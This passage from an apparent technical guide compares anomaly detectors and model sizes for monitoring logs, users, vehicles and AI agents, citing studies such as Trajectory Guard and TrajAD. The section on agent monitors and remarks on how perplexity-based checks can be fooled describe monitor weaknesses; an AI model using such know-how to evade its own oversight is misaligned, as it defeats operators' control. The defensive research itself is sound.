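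A larger model can make the typicality test less effective while making raw surprisal less misleading. In the clothing experiments, the standard PixelCNN had a smaller negative gap than the models with a restricted view. As a negative gap approaches zero, ranking by raw surprisal produces fewer errors, but the typicality test has a smaller difference to detect.

Li and colleagues also note that different definitions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary. In the experiment with clothing and letters, a test that compared the inputs in more detail flagged every batch of ten letters. On digits, the same test flagged only 27% of batches of ten, while the typicality test flagged every batch.

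### Pulling predictions towards normal patterns

Zhou and colleagues developed Normality Constraint Learning, a small module for pretrained models of measurements. The module makes a model's predictions resemble the target system's normal data. It learns from five normal samples and leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged.

The pretrained model first converts each short stretch of a series, called a patch, into a list of numbers, its feature vector z. A singular value decomposition of the normal vectors then finds the k directions v₁, …, v_k that capture most of their content. For each direction, the module moves the vector towards a learned target α_i:

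z̃_i = z + β_i × (α_i − v_i · z) × v_i

The product v_i · z is the vector's current position along that direction, and β_i, between 0 and 2, controls how far it moves. If the current position is 3 and the target is 0.4, β_i = 1 moves it to 0.4 and β_i = 0.5 moves it halfway, to 1.7. Small linear layers calculate α_i and β_i from z, so the correction differs from patch to patch.

This gives k corrected versions of each vector. A penalty during training keeps each version close to the centre for its own direction and away from the centres for other directions. The module averages the versions, turns the average into a prediction and blends this with the pretrained model's prediction, using a learned weight for each measured variable. The anomaly score combines the squared error of the blended prediction with a measure of how poorly the corrected versions match their centres.

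Zhou and colleagues added the module to eight foundation models and tested them on ten datasets. Their main measure, based on precision and recall, improved in all 80 combinations, by an average of 41%. Much of that average comes from the water-treatment data, where Aurora's score rose from 0.13 to 0.65. Without that dataset, the average improvement is about 26%, calculated the same way from their results. The module has about 14,200 trainable parameters on average and takes around two seconds to train. It also beat LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters, on the three models where they compared the two.

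Some of the gain can come without the learned correction. On one collection of web-service data, the full module raised the forecasting model TTM's score from 0.188 to 0.334, while a version that only reconstructed the data from the main normal directions raised it to 0.282. For UniTS on the same data, that version made almost no difference, scoring 0.155 compared with 0.153 originally.

The researchers' proof that blending increases the error on anomalies assumes that the correction moves anomalies away from the patterns the model learned in pretraining. An anomaly that varies along the same directions as normal data may not move that way. The module could also increase the error on harmless behaviour missing from the five samples, by pulling the prediction towards an outdated or incomplete idea of normal. Blending helps detection only if it increases errors on anomalies more than errors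 on new normal data.

### Measuring distance in a model's features

A detector can also ignore the likelihood and look at the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing an input. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's feature vector z is from the average normal vector μ:

d(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal features, so a deviation adds more to the distance in directions where normal data vary little. The detector needs only the model and a set of normal inputs.

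The broad knowledge that makes surprisal a poor signal of novelty may help when detection uses the model's internal features. In the earlier example, a model that had seen backup programs soon gave each USB copy a surprisal near zero. To do so, it had to represent internally that the session looked like a backup. Office sessions would rarely produce that representation, so the features could reveal the anomaly even after surprisal no longer did.

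Barkley and colleagues tested how novelty detection from a model's activations changes with model size, without fine-tuning the models or using class labels. They averaged each text's activations over its tokens and compared the Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, a method that fits a small diffusion model to the features and checks whether the slope and curvature of the density around an input are typical. The normal data were requests to a digital assistant (CLINC150) or film reviews (SST). The anomalies were requests for other services or texts from other collections.

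| Language model | Requests: Mahalanobis | Requests: ReSCOPED | Reviews: Mahalanobis | Reviews: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The largest of the three Qwen3 models has the highest AUROC in every column. The two detectors perform almost equally well on it, so the choice between them matters less. But the older and smaller BERT has the best result on film reviews, so size isn't the only factor.

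Three sizes of the image model DINOv3 show a similar pattern. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Size | CIFAR-10 photographs against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 photographs | ImageNet photographs against NINCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.908 |

Scaling helps most where the anomalies resemble the normal data. All three models easily detect house numbers, which raw likelihood ranks badly, and the AUROC for house numbers falls slightly as the models get larger.

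On the requests, the distance in Qwen3's features scores 0.903, close to the 0.917 that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues got from the ratio calculated with Llama 2, although the studies may have divided the data differently. The distance method also needs no fine-tuned model. Ganguly and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can damage the arrangement of features that distance-based detection relies on, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its logs may do better to take the features from the original model.

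Li and colleagues object that distance in feature space does not measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A model may never learn the features that would separate the two sources. In one of their examples, a network trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Ren and colleagues found a similar result on bacterial DNA. The Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features had an AUROC of 0.525, compared with 0.755 for their likelihood ratio, possibly because the new classes were closely related to the known ones.

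To estimate how much of the error comes from such indistinguishable features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and anomalous photographs. Even with anomalous examples to learn from, and with features from the largest DINOv2 model they tested, its AUROC on the difficult ImageNet-OOD photographs was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Still, the result shows that scaling had not made these anomalies easy to separate.

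A second source of error is that the distance includes features irrelevant to the anomaly, and normal data alone can't show which features those are. Largely for this reason, real detectors did worse than the linear classifier at every size. The best way to weight the directions also varies. Li and colleagues improved detection by treating all directions as equally variable, but when Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, the AUROC was 0.944 with the covariance matrix and only 0.733 with ordinary distance.

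## Choosing a model size to detect unfamiliar behaviour

When an operator trains several models to monitor the actions of users, machines or AI agents, the one that best predicts new normal data can be one of the worst at detecting anomalies. Choosing that model is the obvious approach because operators usually have plenty of normal data and few real anomalies.

*Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (Fournier, Aloise and Costa, 2023) describes sequence models trained on a web server's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Widening the transformer and increasing its layers from two to six cut its loss on new normal data from 0.907 to 0.719. But the larger model also gave high likelihood to unfamiliar behaviour and detected it poorly. The paper reports AUROCs only for the smaller models, so the size of the drop is unknown. An LSTM, a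 recurrent network that reads events one at a time, had almost the same loss as the large transformer (0.720), but its AUROC was about 0.80 or higher for all six kinds of unfamiliar behaviour tested.

In *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection*, Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025) trained 28 configurations of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on synthesised sounds from the cabin of a healthy electric car. Choosing by loss would have selected the configuration with the lowest error on new healthy sounds, which had an AUROC of 0.53 across five kinds of fault. The average over all 28 was 0.74, so a random choice would usually have been better.

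The researchers then chose a configuration using stand-in anomalies, which they made by adding fault-like patterns to healthy recordings. It had an AUROC of 0.88 and was the same one they would have chosen using the real faults. It had six blocks of layers with 8 filters each, while the configuration with the lowest error had a single block with 32 filters. A single block compresses the sound much less, so that network could probably copy faults as well as healthy sound. The experiment is evidence against choosing by lowest error, but it doesn't show that small models are better.

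### A selection procedure

1. List the departures that matter. For the office file server, these might be bulk copying to USB drives, a stranger using an employee's account, and a program that repeats one action.
2. Collect or construct examples of each kind as stand-in anomalies. Use some kinds to choose the model and keep other kinds back for a final test. If both sets contain the same kinds, the test only shows that the model detects more of what it was chosen to detect.
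3. Train several sizes on the same normal data, for example four sizes that each have four times as many parameters as the one before. Keep the context length fixed at first and vary it in a separate comparison.
4. Save checkpoints during training, so that a large model stopped early can compete with a small one trained for longer.
5. For each checkpoint, record the loss on held-out normal data, the spread of the normal scores, the AUROC for each kind of stand-in, and the share of stand-ins caught at an affordable false-alarm rate. Do this for both the mean and the maximum surprisal.
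6. Choose the model by detection, not by loss. If two models detect about equally well, cost can decide.
7. Run the final test once, on the kinds kept back, and repeat the procedure when normal behaviour changes.

Small samples can make these comparisons misleading. With 10,000 held-out normal sessions, about 100 lie above a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, and the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. With only 100 sessions, the threshold depends on one or two of them. If a detector catches 71 of 100 independent stand-ins, its detection rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

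Training each size more than once also helps, because scores can vary between runs. Fournier and colleagues trained each of their networks five times, and one network's AUROC for one kind of behaviour averaged 0.68 with a spread of 0.08.

### Comparing detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate

Suppose the office has 9,990 normal and 10 anomalous sessions a day, and is choosing among the constructed detectors A, B and C from the earlier comparison. B and C have the same mean scores, but C's scores vary less. The table gives approximate daily results at two false-alarm rates.

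| Detector | Normal loss | False alarms at 1% | Anomalies caught at 1% | False alarms at 0.2% | Anomalies caught at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 100 | 7 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 2 bits | 100 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 2 bits | 100 | 7 | 20 | 5 |

Choosing by loss would eliminate A and leave B and C tied, while choosing by detection would eliminate B. At the 1% rate, about one alert in 15 is a real anomaly with A or C, compared with about one in 50 with B. If the analysts can review only about 20 alerts a day, they need the stricter threshold and will miss about half of the anomalies even with A or C.

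### When the model is too small

A model that is too small flags harmless variation as anomalous. Suppose 2% of the office's normal sessions are month-end exports by the accountants. A small model cannot learn when to expect them and gives them a mean surprisal of 5 bits, while all other normal sessions score below 3 bits. An intruder's sessions score 4 bits. Any threshold that catches the intruder also flags every export, which causes twice as many false alarms as a 1% limit allows. To stay within the limit, the operator must raise the threshold to about 5 bits, and the intruder goes unnoticed.

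A larger model may learn the export schedule and score the export sessions below 3 bits too. Even if it also lowers the intruder's score to 3.5 bits, a threshold of 3 bits would flag the intruder but none of these normal sessions.

A model can also be too small, or have too short a context, to detect what is wrong. For example, if an employee normally requests approval before copying a customer database, a model can detect a copy made without approval only if its context reaches back to where the request should have been.

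### Which departures need which kind of capacity

The web-server experiment shows how much the best model depends on the anomaly. Fournier and colleagues recorded the server running normally and under six changes, then scored each web request by perplexity. Their simplest model, a 4-gram, predicts each call from the three before it, using counts of how often each combination occurred in training. The Longformer is a transformer that mostly looks at a limited window of recent calls, which reduces the computation needed for long sequences. The table gives the AUROC.

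| Change to the server | 4-gram | LSTM | Transformer | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy logging to disk | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Script cache switched off | 0.652 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Connection reuse switched off | 0.226 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Encryption switched off | 0.505 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Fewer connections allowed | 0.515 | 0.799 | 0.978 | 0.936 |
| Overloaded processor | 0.009 | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.679 |

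Heavy logging changes which calls are common, so even the 4-gram detects it. The most frequent calls normally receive or read data, but under heavy logging the most frequent call writes data. The 4-gram fails on the other five changes, and for the overloaded processor it ranks nearly every anomalous request as more normal than the normal requests.

The Longformer also has trouble with the overloaded processor. Fournier and colleagues found that the full transformer used calls outside the Longformer's window in this case, so a longer window might help. The LSTM did best on this change but worst of the three neural networks when the server allowed fewer connections. The three networks differ in design as well as context length, so the table does not isolate the effect of context.

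A much simpler check, on request duration, would have caught some of these anomalies. Requests took 1.7 milliseconds on average in normal operation, 6.9 with connection reuse switched off and 13.6 with the processor overloaded. An operator should include such a check among the candidates. Fournier and colleagues also recommend checking the number of calls or the duration of a request, because an attacker could lower a transformer's perplexity by repeating a probable sequence of calls.

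Together with the earlier experiments, these results suggest where to start for different kinds of departure. The stand-ins should then decide.

| Departure | What to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual mix of common events | Small model with a short context | The frequencies give it away |
| A single event never seen before | Maximum surprisal | A mean over a long session hides it |
| An unfamiliar name that keeps recurring | Short context, or maximum surprisal | A model that copies from context soon predicts the name |
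| Familiar events in a slightly wrong order | More parameters or layers | The model has to predict the right order closely |
| A break in a pattern that spans many events | Longer context | The start of the pattern must still be in view |
| Endless repetition of a common event | A limit on counts, or a test that also flags low surprisal | A better model makes the repetition look more normal |
| Activity that is routine in other organisations | Narrower training data, or a likelihood ratio | Broad pretraining makes the activity predictable |

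### Mean or maximum surprisal

As the repeated host name example showed, the choice between mean and maximum can matter as much as the choice of model. *DMFI* (2025), which presents a system for detecting insider threats with language models, combines the two when summarising the scores of a user's actions. It notes that the maximum picks out the most striking action but is more vulnerable to noise than the mean.

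The maximum surprisal also tends to rise with session length. Suppose one normal event in 1,000 has a surprisal above 12 bits, and events are independent. With a 12-bit threshold, a normal session of 10 events has a 1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 100 events has a 9.5% chance. To avoid flagging people for working longer, an operator can set separate thresholds for short and long sessions, or score windows of a fixed number of events. Averaging the few highest surprisals in each window is a compromise between the mean and the maximum.

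### Monitoring users and vehicles

A detector that monitors many people can have a good overall AUROC but still be poor at telling one person's anomalous days from their normal ones. In Angdembay's study of simulated office workers, which scored days by the surprisal of an 8-billion-parameter language model, 99.53% of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC compared days from two different people. An overall AUROC calculated this way mostly measures whether insiders look unusual on their days of misuse compared with other people. Someone reviewing one employee's alerts needs the AUROC calculated within each user, so the operator should record both.

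In another study based on the same family of simulated logs, a more complex model was no better at separating malicious users from normal ones. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) compared a transformer of 5.4 million parameters with a plain autoencoder. Both models received the same sequences of user sessions, and a standard outlier detector then classified their reconstruction errors. On the largest test, the transformer had an AUROC of 0.95 and the autoencoder 1.00 after rounding. The transformer caught more of the malicious users (99.4% against 94.8%) but had a higher false-alarm rate (5.7% against 1.4%).

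Elbasheer and Akinfaderin prefer the transformer because it missed fewer insiders, but it also raised four times as many false alarms, so the comparison is unequal. Given its AUROC, the autoencoder would probably catch more insiders if both models had the same false-alarm rate. They used reconstruction error as the score, not likelihood, so their results don't show which model would do better by surprisal.

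*Good Enough to Learn* (Bogdan, Cazacu and Vasilie, 2025) trained language models from scratch on messages between a car's control units to detect delayed or missing messages. Models with 130 million, 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters predicted the next token correctly 95.6%, 97.0% and 98.6% of the time. The paper reported detection results only for the 400-million-parameter model, so it is unknown whether the largest model's better predictions would have improved detection.

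Their detector flags lines only when several in a row exceed a perplexity threshold, which filters out isolated spikes. Before measuring detection, they fine-tuned the model to be less certain at known anomalies. The detector then found 60% of the anomalous lines, and 90% of the lines it flagged were labelled as anomalies. When they counted stretches of consecutive anomalies instead of single lines, both figures were 81%. The labels came from a rule-based system that the researchers consider unreliable, so the true figures may differ.

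The vehicle study also suggests a substitute for long context that requires less computation. The longest context the researchers could use, 4,096 tokens, held about 82 log lines and covered only a quarter of the variation in the intervals between messages. So they gave each line an extra field with the time since the last message of the same type, which lets the model detect a delay even if that earlier message is no longer in the context. In the office log, a field for the number of days since the employee last used a USB drive could serve the same purpose.

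### Detectors for the actions of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in a series of steps, such as searching a database and then sending an email. Two detectors published in 2026 check these sequences for faults, and both are small compared with current language models.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a recurrent network that summarises an agent's plan in 128 numbers. The network trains on 5,752 good plans, learning to reconstruct each plan's steps and to match each plan to its own task rather than to other tasks. The mismatched pairs serve as constructed bad examples. Advani then had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other good plans, and used the altered plans to set the threshold and as part of the final test.

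On two collections of such plans, the F1 scores were 0.88 and 0.94. Reconstruction alone reached 0.75 on the validation data, compared with 0.92 for both objectives together. The detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous sequences from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. These two sets contain no normal sequences, so they can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate. The published precision and recall on the constructed anomalies imply that the detector flagged roughly 5% of good plans. At that rate, an operator with 9,990 normal sessions a day would get about 500 false alarms.

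Advani's small detector takes 32 milliseconds per plan, while the fastest language model asked to judge the same plans took 557. The most accurate language model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is far behind the models of late 2026. It had an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the detector. As one would expect from its limited capacity, the detector did worse on longer plans, with an F1 of 0.96 on plans of two to five steps and 0.87 on plans of eleven or more. Advani attributes the drop to the fixed summary of 128 numbers, which makes long but valid plans hard to reconstruct.

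The other detector, from *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label a sequence as normal or anomalous and to name the first wrong step. The researchers built a dataset of 63,484 sequences, half of them anomalous, and kept 10% for testing. They made the anomalies by altering a step in a good sequence and having a language model continue from there. The anomalous sequences include ones where the agent fails the task, wastes steps or carries on when it should stop.

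| Model | F1, averaged over both labels | Wrong step located |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned (*TrajAD*) | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the same data reached an F1 of only 79.0%, 2.8 points below the 4-billion-parameter model, and Liu and colleagues conclude that size is not the main limit. The gap is weak evidence that the larger model is worse, because the amount of training data had a bigger and equally puzzling effect. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 85.3% with 50,000 training examples and did worse with more.

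Liu and colleagues also trained the detector on four domains and tested it on a fifth, tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. The F1 on that domain was 83.1%, almost the same as with training on all five. But the same three kinds of anomaly appeared in training and in the test, so the result shows only that the detector can handle unfamiliar tasks. Holding out whole kinds of behaviour would test whether it can also handle unfamiliar kinds of fault.

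Both detectors learn from constructed bad examples, so neither is a test of raw likelihood. Their results support using a small specialised model, but they do not show how model size affects surprisal on agents' actions. An operator who scores an agent by surprisal should try monitors from more than one model family, because the experiments on machine-written text suggest that a large model may predict the output of a similar model well even when the behaviour is unfamiliar.

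### When stand-in anomalies mislead

The procedure depends on stand-ins that rank the candidate models in roughly the same order as real anomalies would. Kunte and colleagues tested this by choosing a configuration with one type of real fault and measuring it on the others. On four of the five faults, every configuration chosen this way beat the average one, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00. But the procedure can't help if none of the candidates detects the anomaly. On the fifth fault, a faint modulation of the sound, the chosen configurations stayed near chance whichever fault they were chosen with, and even the best overall configuration reached only 0.60.

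Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, found that how much stand-in anomalies help in choosing a model depends on how closely they resemble real ones. They chose among ten pretrained image models, which detected anomalies by comparing internal features, and made the stand-ins by using an image generator to blend pairs of normal pictures. They ran 200 tests, each treating a different bird species as normal and all others as anomalies. Using the stand-ins, they picked the best model in 109 tests, while the largest model was the best in only 32.

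Choosing with stand-ins raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.982 for the largest model to 0.988. The gain was bigger, from 0.653 to 0.737, when the only anomaly was the species hardest to tell apart from the normal one. But on photographs of 15 industrial products, choosing with the same kind of stand-in gave the best model only twice, while the largest model was best four times. Real defects in these products are often small, local changes, which blended pictures do not resemble.

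Stand-ins that are too easy to detect don't help rank models either. When Fung and colleagues used pictures of unrelated things, nearly every model detected them almost perfectly. Another company's logs would have the same flaw, because a model could detect them from the server names alone. A harder and more useful test is to put a colleague's name on one employee's sessions, which imitates a stolen account while keeping the office's format and vocabulary. However, a real thief may imitate the account's owner, and so resemble them more closely than a colleague doing ordinary work would.

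### When normal behaviour changes

A threshold that suits last month's normal data may work poorly on this month's. In *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, Islam and Miranskyy (2026) tested four kinds of neural network and a simpler method, Isolation Forest, on 29 datasets, mostly from cloud computing systems. They set every threshold on data from the training period. On their measure, a perfect detector scores 100, one that never raises an alarm scores 0, and too many false alarms make the score negative.

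On one set of measurements, the four networks scored between −3,235 and −8,292, while Isolation Forest scored 47. Islam and Miranskyy found that the data for some applications had drifted from the training data even while nothing was wrong, which raised the networks' reconstruction errors. No method was best on every set, and the networks did better than Isolation Forest on several others.

An operator can also choose between the tied detectors A and C by their sensitivity to drift. Suppose new office software raises the mean surprisal of normal sessions by 0.2 bits under both models, and the operator keeps the old thresholds. A's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2.7%, or about 270 false alarms a day. C's rises to 9.2%, or about 920 a day, because its normal scores lie closer together, so the same shift pushes more of them over the threshold. If the software changes often, A may be the better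 choice even though it predicts normal data worse. The increase in surprisal may differ between the models, so the operator should measure it for each on sessions recorded after an earlier change.

Resetting the threshold on recent normal data brings the false-alarm rate back down, but it doesn't restore lost detection if anomalies now look more like normal sessions. Retraining may restore it, but the new model's score gap can differ from the old one's, so the operator should run the stand-ins again before using it. Recent data may also include sessions from an intruder who has been active for weeks. A model retrained on those sessions can learn to treat the intruder's behaviour as normal, and a larger model may learn this from fewer examples. Before switching models, the operator can score the new training sessions with the old model and review the most surprising ones.
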